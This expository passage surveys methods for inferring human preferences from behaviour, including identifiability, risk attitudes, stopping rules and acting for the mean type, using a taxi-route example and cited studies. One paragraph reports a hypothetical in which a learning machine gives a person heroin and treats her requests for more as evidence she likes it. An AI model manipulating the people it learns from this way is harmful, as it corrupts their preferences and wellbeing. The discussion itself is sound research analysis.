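Researchers restore identification by assuming more or observing more. They can assume that the reward has a known form with few unknown parameters, as in the taxi example, which allows only one θ. They can also fix the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe Lee, Sudhir and Wang's (2026) model of people who read serial fiction, in which giving up the story has a reward of zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so researchers cannot detect the error from the data.

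The other approach is to watch the person in a second environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved, according to Rawat and Rust, that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. In the taxi example, this would mean watching the passenger before and after the roadworks. Some predictions don't require a second environment, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the observations.

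Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), whose experiment Rawat and Rust also describe, disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A system whose learned reward depended on how the robot normally moved then failed completely, while one that had separated the reward from the movement learned to crawl. The guarantee behind the second system holds only when the same action in the same state always has the same outcome and the reward depends on the state alone.

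### Preferences, beliefs and mistakes

A passenger's false beliefs can make it impossible to learn her type from her trips. If she has θ = 0.01 but thinks that route A has a variance of 1,600, she prefers route B by 10. A well-informed passenger with θ = 0.05 has the same preference, so an observer cannot tell the two apart, however many trips they take.

Economists often avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An observer who already knows what people want can instead infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer the players' beliefs about their chances from the directions of their serves, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices. An assistant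 can rarely do this, because it doesn't know in advance what its user wants.

In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) extended the difficulty to errors of every kind. They divided a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. A machine observes only the behaviour, and even a complete record of it fits many combinations of reward function and planner. Suppose a passenger takes route B on 99.3 per cent of trips. At least three accounts fit this record equally well. She may have θ = 0.05 and usually pick the better route, with β = 0.5. She may instead have θ = 0, which makes route A better for her by 5, and usually pick the worse route, with β = −1. Or she may have no preference and take B out of habit.

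This ambiguity does harm even if nothing changes, because the car should take route B if the first account is right and route A if the second is. In the bridge example, the ambiguity did harm only after the roads changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify her preferences. An account in which she acts sensibly on her wants can be changed, with little more than a minus sign, into one in which she has the opposite wants and acts against them, and both fit the same behaviour. An account based on habit can leave out wants altogether. A realistic description of someone with many particular biases is longer than any of these, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

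The argument assumes that the machine has only behaviour as evidence and starts with no restriction on how wants lead to behaviour. Practical methods do impose such a restriction. Boltzmann choice with a positive β, for example, rules out the perverse passenger. That restriction is surely reasonable, but it can't be derived from the record of choices.

The online post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, since nearly all the difficulty is in updating it. A machine needs a joint prior over both what people want and how they act on it. The post also warns that if a machine can influence the person it learns from and treats her every choice as roughly rational, it could give her heroin and then count her requests for more as evidence that she likes it.

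Commenters disputed the warning. In a cooperative game of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described, the person's reward function stays the same, so a machine that follows Bayes' rule consistently cannot expect to push its own beliefs in a convenient direction. A person who knows that the machine is learning from her would also try to signal what she wants. One commenter accepted, however, that the game has to assume some link between rewards and behaviour, and that a machine with the wrong link would learn the wrong preferences and act on them. A machine that only watches during the learning phase cannot influence the choices it learns from, so the heroin problem doesn't arise, but it still has to interpret those choices.

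### When the person has something to fall back on

A passenger's circumstances can make her look bolder than she is. Suppose a train runs near both routes, and she can switch to it when traffic is bad, for a total journey of 35 minutes. Route A then takes 10 or 35 minutes, with a mean of 22.5 and a variance of 156. Route B takes 25 or 35 minutes, with a mean of 30 and a variance of 25. For the cautious passenger with θ = 0.05, the risk-adjusted costs are now 30.3 for A and 31.3 for B. At β = 0.5 she picks route A on 62 per cent of trips, compared with 0.7 per cent without the train. If the car observes only her choice of route and its model leaves out the train, one choice of A will lead it to assign a 99 per cent probability to θ = 0.01.

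*Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) proves a general version of this for people who maximise expected utility. An *outside option* is something a person can turn to after she has seen how a gamble turned out. For example, a firm whose project fails can declare bankruptcy, and someone who built a house in a hurricane zone may get disaster relief. If the outside option is independent of the gamble, having one always makes a person's behaviour less risk-averse. Conversely, any observed fall in risk aversion could be the result of some outside option.

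An observer who doesn't know what a person can fall back on learns only that she is at least as risk-averse as she appears. Watching more of her choices among gambles shows more precisely how she behaves, but not how much more cautious she would be without the fallback. Curello and colleagues also show that if two people have the same fallback, the one who behaves more cautiously is more risk-averse. A bank could therefore rank clients who have the same protection against losses by their risk aversion, even if it could not measure how risk-averse each one is.

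If the train keeps running, the car's mistake about the passenger does no harm, because route A suits her. On the first day without a train, the car's regret is 10. The state that the machine records should therefore include a person's fallback options as well as the traffic.

### What uncertain choices reveal

Risky outcomes complicate the machine's task, but without them it could not learn a passenger's attitude to risk from her choice of route. If the two routes always took exactly 30 and 35 minutes, θ would multiply a variance of zero, and every passenger would prefer the 30-minute route whatever her θ.

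*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies what can be learned about a person's preferences from repeated yes-or-no decisions made without certainty about the right answer, such as a doctor's decisions about whether to treat emergency patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss gives the treatment whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If every case is obvious, doctors with c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 make identical decisions. Only the first would treat a patient with a 50 per cent chance of a heart attack, so that decision tells them apart.

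By watching many decisions, an observer can narrow down the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. To place c within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) ÷ (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, p = 1, and finding c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When every case is obvious, no method can find c at all.

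Their result allows for some systematic errors. For example, a doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best possible use of them. If the observer knows what the doctor ignores, her decisions reveal c as quickly as those of a perfect doctor. If the observer doesn't know, the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and identifying c requires a further technical condition. If the observer knows only that the doctor is close to optimal, even unlimited data are not enough. An observer can therefore separate preferences from mistakes when the mistakes have a suitable structure, which partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann.

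These are theorems, not findings about real doctors, and they require strong assumptions. The observer must know each patient's probability of a heart attack, given what the doctor could see. The doctor must also minimise expected loss, but people often judge risks in ways that depart from expected utility theory.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, asked how far an observer can infer a person's attitude to risk from a sequence of choices. In their model, a person collects money over several steps and maximises the expected utility of the total. The observer knows how much each action pays and has to infer the utility function. In one of their examples, a person with no winnings chooses a sure €50 over a gamble that pays €150 or nothing, but takes the gamble when she already has €1,000. An observer who ignored her winnings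 would think she was inconsistent.

Even if her behaviour in one environment is known perfectly, many utility functions usually fit it. Lazzati and Metelli show that two such functions may have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities or the payments change. They also show that, even in the original environment, a policy can be almost optimal according to one function and much worse according to the other.

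Watching her in more environments helps, because the right utility function has to explain her behaviour in all of them. A theorem shows that, with at least three states, two actions and two steps, an observer who knew her optimal policies for every possible set of probabilities and payments could identify the function uniquely. No real period of observation provides nearly that much information, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a short record to be enough, even though her behaviour across all those environments would reveal the function.

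Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 people from their lab what they would do in a five-step game at different levels of winnings. Ten gave answers that depended on what they had already won, which the model allows and standard methods do not. This supports their description of how people behave more than it supports the recovery of anyone's utility function, because the answers came from a single environment and many utility functions fitted them.

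### How fast the evidence builds up

When choices do distinguish the possible types, the time the car needs depends on how differently those types behave. Each choice multiplies the odds between two types by the ratio of the probabilities they give to that choice. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log-odds after T trips = initial log-odds + the sum over all trips of ln[P(choice | true type) ÷ P(choice | other type)]

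The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two types' choice probabilities is the average value of a term in the sum, weighted by how often the true type makes each choice. It is zero when the probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. It is measured in *nats*, and each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The figures for the two routes at β = 0.5 are as follows.

| True type | Change in log-odds after an A | Change in log-odds after a B | Average per trip |
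|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 | +4.69 (73.1% of trips) | −1.31 (26.9%) | 3.1 nats |
| θ = 0.05 | −4.69 (0.7% of trips) | +1.31 (99.3%) | 1.3 nats |

Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 on the passenger's type takes 4.6 nats of evidence, which is the average amount from about one and a half trips if she is tolerant and three and a half if she is cautious. A short period of observation can also point to the wrong type. About 2 per cent of the time, the tolerant passenger takes route B on all of her first three trips, and the car then assigns a 98 per cent probability to her being cautious.

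The kind of trip matters as well as the number. If the two routes had the same variance, both types would choose with the same probabilities, and the car would learn nothing about which type it was watching. A trip is nearly as uninformative when one route is much better for both types. If route B took 50 minutes on average, both types would prefer A, and each trip would provide only 0.4 nats about the cautious passenger and 0.1 about the tolerant one. If it took 39 minutes, each type would prefer her own route by 6, and each trip would provide 2.7 nats about either. A machine that can only watch can't seek out these more informative trips, as it could if it chose its own questions.

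Similar types take much longer to separate. Distinguishing θ = 0.05 from θ = 0.04 on the original routes, again at odds of 99 to 1, would take about 350 trips. Changing the routes can make it possible to identify a passenger's type, but this may still take many trips. The careful passenger with θ = 0.01 and the careless one with θ = 0 behave identically on the original pair. If route B took 39 minutes, the careful passenger would take route A on 95 per cent of trips and the careless one on 86 per cent. If the passenger is the careful one, the car would still need nearly 100 of these trips to reach 99 to 1.

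Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found a similar gap in simulations. The simulated decision makers' beliefs, utilities and reliability, which corresponds to β, were all unknown. Their choices under uncertainty revealed their reliability fairly well but barely separated beliefs from utilities, since a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. Choices between gambles with stated odds don't depend on those beliefs, and Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of such gambles identifies the utilities.

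Helzner found that replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with gambles at stated odds narrowed the range of plausible utilities by only 0.8 per cent. By contrast, increasing the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in estimated reliability by 27 per cent. He had not designed the gambles to be as informative as possible, so a better set might have helped more.

### When a robot has seen enough

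Passengers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.05 both prefer route B, so a car choosing between routes A and B does not need 350 trips to tell them apart. The relevant quantity is how much worse off the passenger could be because of the remaining uncertainty about θ. Trinh and colleagues used this idea to decide when a robot can stop watching demonstrations.

They measure the cost as *normalised regret*:

normalised regret = (value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy) ÷ (value of the best policy − value of acting at random)

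A score of 0 means the robot's policy is as good as the best one, and a score of 1 means it is no better than random. The division is necessary because multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten does not change her behaviour if she always picks the best action, so a limit on regret in raw units would mean little.

Because the robot doesn't know the person's true reward function, it draws many reward functions from its posterior and calculates what its normalised regret would be under each. It then sorts the results and finds the level that 95 per cent of them fall below, which is the *value at risk*. To allow for error from the limited number of draws, it uses a value slightly further up the list. If that value is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.3, the robot stops watching. Otherwise, it asks for another demonstration.

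In the taxi example, a random policy takes each route half the time, so always taking the wrong route has twice the regret of choosing at random, which is a normalised regret of 2 for either type of passenger. Starting from even odds, the car can stop observing once the probability of one type reaches 95 per cent, which happens after a single A on the first trip or three Bs in a row. The drawback of normalising is that a mistake by which the cautious passenger loses 10 gets the same score as one by which the tolerant passenger loses 2, so the rule requires as much evidence against the small loss as against the large one.

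Trinh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated five-by-five grids with four kinds of square. After five or six demonstrations, the estimated limit on regret was close to zero and nearly always correct. They also calculated how many demonstrations two older methods would need for a guarantee at the same confidence level. The numbers ranged from 64,963, for a threshold of 0.5, to 3,654,126, for a threshold of 0.1.

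The gap is so large partly because the older guarantees rely on loose inequalities about how often the expert visits each state. The newer method draws stronger conclusions from each demonstration by assuming a prior and a choice model, so its confidence estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions. The simulations also suited it because each demonstration was optimal and started from a randomly chosen state, whereas a commuter may show the car the same junction every morning.

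The researchers compared their rule with two simpler ones. One stopped when new demonstrations no longer changed the robot's policy. It often stopped too soon, because several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. The other checked the policy against demonstrations the robot had set aside. It was about as accurate as the new rule but needed more demonstrations.

A separate test replaced some of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The rule's accuracy stayed above 95 per cent until about 30 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. But the rate of the more dangerous error, stopping before the policy was good enough, stayed below 5 per cent only until about 20 per cent were suboptimal.

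Eleven people then taught the robot in a grid world and a driving game, without knowing which stopping rule it was using. Some received a reward function and others designed their own. The table shows the share of states they had to demonstrate and their ratings of the final policy out of 5.

| Stopping rule | Grid: states shown | Grid: rating | Driving: states shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
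| Limit on normalised regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Check against set-aside demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People made mistakes in 14 per cent of their grid demonstrations and 8 per cent of their driving ones, both within the range that the rule tolerated in simulation.

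The participants needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose especially informative examples. If so, a machine that watches someone go about her day will probably learn more slowly, because she isn't trying to teach it.

The main practical limitation was computing time, since the robot had to repeat its random walk through possible reward functions after every demonstration. Faster approximations to the posterior, such as the one Bajgar and colleagues published in 2026, could reduce that time, but if the approximation were overconfident, a stopping rule based on it would be too.

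Lazzati and Metelli worked out how many observations are enough to learn about a person's attitude to risk. To check whether one proposed utility function explains her behaviour to within a tolerance of ε, they require a number of observed sequences in each environment that grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many. For a whole family of utility functions, the number grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance takes about sixteen times as many. These guarantees cover the hardest cases, so far fewer observations may be enough for a particular person.

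## Acting for the average type

When the observation window closes, the machine has a probability for each type but can follow only one policy. Comparing every policy under every type would take far too much computing in most problems. Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that the machine can instead average the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and find the best policy for that average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this theorem to the deployment phase of their game and restated it in terms of types, so that the robot acts as though the person had the mean type.

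If reward is linear in θ and the machine will learn nothing more about θ, then the policy that is best for the mean type has the highest expected reward (the mean-type theorem). *Linear* means that reward is a sum of terms, each a number in θ times a quantity that does not depend on the type, plus perhaps a part that is the same for everyone. The taxi's risk-adjusted cost has this form because it is the mean cost, which is the same for all passengers, plus θ times the variance.

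### Why averaging works

Take any policy, and let d(s) be the number of times it can be expected to visit state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value to a person of type θ is then

value = sum over all states of d(s) × R(s, θ)

where R(s, θ) is the reward she gets from state s. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on what she wants. When the machine averages over types, it can therefore move the average inside the sum:

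average over θ of [sum of d(s) × R(s, θ)] = sum of d(s) × [average over θ of R(s, θ)]

The left side is the policy's expected value, given the machine's uncertainty. The right side is its value to a single person whose reward function is the average one. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both. If R is linear in θ, the average of R(s, θ) is R at the mean θ.

In the taxi example, after one choice of B, the car gives θ = 0.05 a probability of 0.79. The mean type is 0.79 × 0.05 + 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.0416. For this type, route A costs 46.6 and route B costs 39.2. Averaging the costs for the two types gives the same figures: 0.79 × 50 + 0.21 × 34 = 46.6 for A, and 0.79 × 40 + 0.21 × 36 = 39.2 for B.

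The policy for the mean type also has the lowest expected regret, because the best value achievable for each type does not depend on which policy the machine chooses. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this to identify when the remaining uncertainty is harmless. Regret is never negative, so if the mean-type policy has zero expected regret, it is best for every type that is still possible.

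Ramachandran and Amir proved their theorem for a finite number of states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof that also covers continuous states, such as the position of a robot arm. The proof requires bounded rewards, and either discounting or a fixed limit on the number of steps. Without conditions like these, the sums might be infinite, and changing the order of the averages could change the answer.

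### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot that helps a person make office supplies. Her type θ lies between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She acts once, making two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then acts once, making 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. Suppose it knows that she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. The robot can then infer from her choice which third of the range contains θ, and the mean type is the middle of that third.

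| What she makes | Mean type | Value of 90 staples | Value of 50 of each | Value of 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

After two staples, the robot acts as though θ were exactly 1/6 and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average. After one of each, it acts as though θ were 1/2. Every item is then worth the same, so it makes the mixed batch because that contains 100 items instead of 90.

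The mixed batch is a compromise worth 50 to everyone. Anyone with θ below 4/9 would prefer 90 staples, and anyone with θ above 5/9 would prefer 90 paperclips. Only a third of the types that remain possible after she makes one of each would choose the mixed batch for themselves. It is still the robot's best choice, because its expected regret is 3.3, compared with 8.3 for either single-item batch.

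A compromise can even be the wrong action for every possible type. If θ is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, the robot makes the mixed batch again. Either type would prefer 90 of her favourite item, which would be worth 81 to her. But the robot does not know which item that is, and a guess would be worth 81 half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 45. Only the mean of θ affects the robot's choice, so it acts as it would if it were certain that θ = 0.5.

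The rule about thirds is an assumption made for this example. A person who made what she valued most on her own turn would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5, though a person who wants to teach the robot has a reason to do so more often. If the robot expects her to make what she values most, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5 when she makes two staples. The mean type is then 1/4, and the 90 staples are worth 67.5 instead of 75.

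### What the theorem assumes

**Linearity.** Averaging reward functions is always safe, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards whatever form they take. Averaging types is only guaranteed to work if the rewards are also linear in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this condition out of their theorem, although their game allows rewards that are not linear in θ. Their paperclip example and their experiments satisfy the condition.

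Acting for the mean type can fail. Suppose a heating system serves someone who is comfortable only within one degree of her preferred temperature, which is equally likely to be 18 or 24 degrees. The mean type prefers 21 degrees, but she is certain to be uncomfortable at that temperature. Setting the heating to either 18 or 24 gives her an even chance of comfort. If comfort has a reward of 1 and discomfort a reward of 0, the average of the two reward functions is correctly 0.5 at each of those settings and 0 at 21.

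The same mistake can come from how a programmer represents the type. Suppose the car gives θ = 0.05 a probability of 0.25 and θ = 0.01 a probability of 0.75. The mean θ is 0.02, which is above the tie point of 1/60, so the car takes route B. If the program averages the logarithm of θ instead, the result corresponds to θ = 0.015, and the car takes route A. Route B is the right choice, with an expected regret of 1.5 compared with 2.5 for A. Averaging θ itself leads to the right choice because the cost is linear in θ, not in its logarithm.

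In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell's proof for the deployment phase relies almost entirely on the fact that the distribution of θ stays fixed while the robot acts. If the robot could still learn, an action might be worth taking for what it reveals. Suppose again that θ is 0.1 or 0.9, and that the robot makes two batches. If the first contains only one kind of item, the person's reaction shows which kind she prefers. Making the mixed batch twice is worth 100. A first batch of 90 staples is worth 45 on average, but the robot then knows what to make next and gets 81, for an average total of 126.

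**Neutrality to type risk.** The theorem concerns average regret, so a 10 per cent chance of a regret of 100 counts the same as a certain regret of 10. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) objects that a robot that plans for the mean ignores the uncertainty its designers worked to measure. The robot in that paper instead plans for the worst of several reward functions sampled from its posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem too broadly. They measure a policy's loss from every starting state and claim that the mean reward gives the best policy for every *p-norm*, whether the losses are combined by taking their sum, the largest single loss, or something in between. Their argument works for the sum but not for the largest loss. Suppose a passenger starts some trips at home and others at work, and has one of two equally likely types. From both places, route X gives one type a loss of 1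 and the other a loss of 0, while route Y does the reverse. If the car always takes X, its largest loss is 1 for one type and 0 for the other, an average of 0.5. If it takes X from home and Y from work, its largest loss is 1 for both types. The sum of the losses is the same on average for both plans, so a tiny extra advantage for Y at work would make the mean reward favour the second plan, even though its expected largest loss is higher.

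**A common scale.** Averaging the rewards of different types assumes that one unit of reward means the same for all of them. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't affect the choice of policy if every policy runs for the same length of time, but multiplying them by ten gives that type ten times the influence. In the paperclip example, the weights θ and 1 − θ always add up to 1 by convention, not because the robot observed it.

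**Correct probabilities.** The policy is best on average only if the posterior is right, and an error in the choice model can change what the machine does. In the taxi example, the car should take route B if the probability of θ = 0.05 is above 1/6, because the regret from wrongly taking A is five times as large as the regret from wrongly taking B. Suppose the two types start with equal probabilities and the passenger chooses A. If the choice model uses β = 0.5, the probability of θ = 0.05 falls to 0.01, and the car also takes A. If it uses β = 0.1, the probability falls only to 0.33, and the car takes B even though she chose A.

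Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the choice model by learning the mean reward directly. They train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples of people's behaviour paired with known rewards. Training penalises the square of each error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, so with enough examples the network's output approaches the average reward function given the behaviour. By the theorem, this average is all the machine needs.

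They also show that if the predicted rewards are everywhere within δ of the true average, the resulting policy loses at most 2δ ÷ (1 − γ) in expected value, which is 20δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The method needs people whose rewards are already known, and the next person has to behave as they did. It could predict wrongly for someone who expresses her wishes in a new way.

### The most probable type and a randomly drawn type

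A machine could instead act for the single most probable type, which statisticians call the *maximum a posteriori* or MAP estimate. Trinh and colleagues' robot does this, and uses the rest of its posterior only to estimate how much regret it risks. A machine could also draw one type at random from the posterior and act for that type, much as Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit drew a utility function in 2001.

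Suppose one passenger in ten has θ = 0.05 and a new passenger chooses B once. With β = 0.5, the probability that she has θ = 0.05 rises to 0.29, and the mean type is now 0.022.

| The car acts for | Route taken | Expected regret per trip |
|---|---|---|
| The mean type | B | 1.4 |
| The most probable type | A | 2.9 |
| A type drawn at random | A with probability 0.71, B with probability 0.29 | 2.5 |

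Acting for the most probable type, θ = 0.01, ignores how much worse the other mistake would be. Drawing a type at random mixes the two routes, so its expected regret lies between theirs. Random draws are useful while a machine is still learning, because they lead it to try different actions and see how people respond, but they lose this benefit once the observation window has closed.

The most probable type can be a much worse guide than in this example. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) proves that a policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose an action is worth 1 to a type with 99 per cent probability and −150 to a type with 1 per cent probability, while doing nothing is worth zero to both. Taking the action is best for the more probable type, but its expected value is 0.99 −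 1.50 = −0.51. Tossing a coin to decide whether to act would halve the expected loss, and doing nothing would avoid it.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim object to the mean because it includes infinitely many reward functions that do not fit the observed behaviour. Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and no reward in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is always best to try to move right.

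An observer sees an expert do this in every state and has to estimate the rewards at the two ends. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the best policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end when it starts there, unlike the expert. The MAP estimate leads to the expert's policy.

Choi and Kim also compared the two approaches on simulated grids, using the same Boltzmann choice model for each. When both had the correct prior, the MAP estimate lost less value in all four settings where both were tested. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 compared with 2.21) and small in the others (for example, 0.41 compared with 0.50).

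These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the best average over rewards drawn from the posterior, not the best result for any particular reward function. The five-state example has only one true reward function. On the grids, the true rewards came from the prior, but the expert always followed the optimal policy, whereas under the choice model the expert sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers also had to approximate the posterior mean with a random walk, and they averaged over only ten sets of training data. If the prior, the choice model and the computation were all exact, the MAP estimate could not do better on average than the posterior mean.

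The experiments show that the mean can be the worse choice in practice. If a person's behaviour is known to be nearly optimal, a choice model with too low a β leaves a lot of probability on reward functions she does not have, and all of them affect the mean. Ramachandran and Amir, however, warn against using the highest peak when the posterior has several separate ones, because it may represent the whole distribution poorly.

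### Choosing chatbot responses by average taste

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) applies the theorem to a much longer list of preferences. People disagree about what makes a good response, so a company with access to several language models could choose which model's response to show each user. The paper estimates what this would be worth.

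The researchers started with 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous responses to their question and pick the better one or reject both. In their choice model, the value of a response depends on its accuracy, on 13 features of its style, such as length, tables and emoji, and on the model that wrote it. Each user has her own weights for most of these. The votes are too loosely linked to individuals for the researchers to estimate any one person's weights, so they estimated how the weights vary across the population. They use that distribution as the prior for a new user.

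The average of this distribution describes many people badly. A user with average tastes prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54 per cent of the time, yet 42 per cent of users prefer the response without the table. Similarly, the average user slightly likes emoji, but 46 per cent of users dislike them.

To measure the value of knowing a user's tastes, the researchers collected ten models' responses to 4,916 questions and drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution. The baseline was to always show the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average value of the ten. Against this baseline, picking the best response for the average user won 54 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for picking the best response for the particular user. Choosing for the particular user rather than the average one accounted for 69 per cent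 of the total gain in utility.

A company would have to learn these tastes from a user's choices. In a second simulation, with 200 users, the program showed each user two responses per round, one from the model it currently estimated to be best for her and one from another model chosen at random. After each choice, it updated its posterior by Bayes' rule. It then picked responses for the posterior mean of her tastes. Fradkin and colleagues justify using the mean on the grounds that utility is linear in tastes.

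After ten rounds, the program had closed 29 per cent of the utility gap between serving the average user and knowing the individual, measured on 800 questions it had not used for learning. After forty rounds, it had closed 58 per cent of the gap and its win rate had risen to 60 per cent. The program approximated the posterior mean. For each of 11 possible weights for accuracy, it found the most probable style and model tastes, then averaged the results by probability. This works well if the posterior for each weight is close to a bell curve, whose peak is also its mean.

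The program chose some of its own comparisons, which a machine that only observes cannot do. In another simulation, closer to passive observation, the program received each user's choices between randomly paired models and then assigned her one model for all her questions. After 40 choices, it achieved about three fifths of the gain it would have achieved if given her tastes, with a win rate of 53 per cent rather than 55 per cent. Even the full gain was small, because the program had to commit to a model before receiving any responses.

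The votes and the models' responses in this study are real, but the users, their feedback and all the win rates are simulated. The simulated users meet the theorem's conditions by design. Their utility is linear in their tastes, they choose as the choice model predicts, and their tastes come from the same distribution that the program uses as its prior.

Real users may differ most in how stable their tastes are. Fradkin and colleagues could not distinguish lasting differences between people from changes in one person's tastes between votes, and they assumed in their simulations that all the variation was lasting. If some of it is temporary, 40 past choices would be less useful for predicting what a user will want next, and the benefit of learning her tastes would be smaller than in the simulations.

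## Averaging over types when outcomes are risky

A passenger has to set off before anyone knows how long the journey will take, whereas a chatbot user can read a response before judging it. The car therefore faces both outcome risk, from the traffic, and type risk, from not knowing the passenger's type. Capponi and colleagues handle each risk with its own *risk measure*, a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number.

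### One risk measure inside another

The machine in their model chooses its policy to minimise

M[ H(total cost, θ) ]

where H is the person's risk measure, which depends on her type, and M is the machine's.

The calculation first applies H, which takes the possible journey times for each type and returns that passenger's score for the route. Route A scores 34 if θ = 0.01 and 50 if θ = 0.05. These scores already include the outcome risk, so the only remaining uncertainty is the passenger's type. M then combines the scores. If M is the plain average and the two types are equally likely, route A gets 42 and route B gets 38. A machine designed to avoid serving any type badly would use a different M. If the car knows the passenger's type, there is only one score, and she and the car minimise the same number.

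The order matters because the passenger knows her own type. The 10 or 50 minutes are a gamble for her, so her dislike of variance applies to them. It doesn't apply to the 34 or 50, which are uncertain only to the car.

Putting the passenger's own risk measure on the inside assumes that the machine should adopt her attitude to risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, call this the deferential view. They compare it with the view that an outside standard fixes the right attitude and the view that the machine may use any reasonable attitude, including its developer's. They argue that the choice depends partly on why people avoid risk. Suppose a financial adviser makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client was cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she objects to the gamble itself,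 she has lost something she values even though she is richer. A cautious client may also want a comfortable retirement, which a lifetime of safe investments might not provide. The adviser then has to decide which of the client's attitudes to defer to.

With the plain average outside and risk-adjusted cost inside, the car can still act for the mean type. For any policy,

average over θ of (mean cost + θ × variance) = mean cost + (average θ) × variance

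The state-by-state proof of the mean-type theorem doesn't cover this case, because the variances of individual streets don't always add up to the variance of the journey. If two streets each have a variance of 100 and are always delayed by the same amount, the journey has a variance of 400, not 200. But for any complete policy, the mean and variance of the total cost are fixed numbers, so the score is still linear in θ. Correlated delays make the best policy harder to find, since the car can't plan each street separately, but they don't change which θ it should plan for. Variance can also be replaced with another measure of spread. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes a family of such scores, all linear in θ, including one that counts only deviations on the bad side of the mean.

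### The average type on two routes

Let p be the probability that θ = 0.01. The mean type is then 0.05 − 0.04p, which is below the tie point of 1/60 when p exceeds 5/6. The averaging car therefore takes route B when p is below 5/6 and route A when p is above it. Route B has an expected regret of 2p, because it is worse than route A by 2 for the tolerant passenger, and route A has an expected regret of 10(1 − p). A car that ignores risk sets θ = 0, compares 30 with 35, and always takes A.

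| p | Mean type | Averaging car takes | Its expected regret | Regret of ignoring risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | B | 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | B | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | B | 1 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | B | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5/6 | 0.0167 | either | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | A | 0 | 0 |

The averaging car does worst at p = 5/6, where it switches routes, although it is most uncertain about the passenger's type at p = 0.5. With even odds, route B does fairly little harm when it is the wrong choice. Above p = 5/6, the two cars behave identically, so accounting for risk makes no difference.

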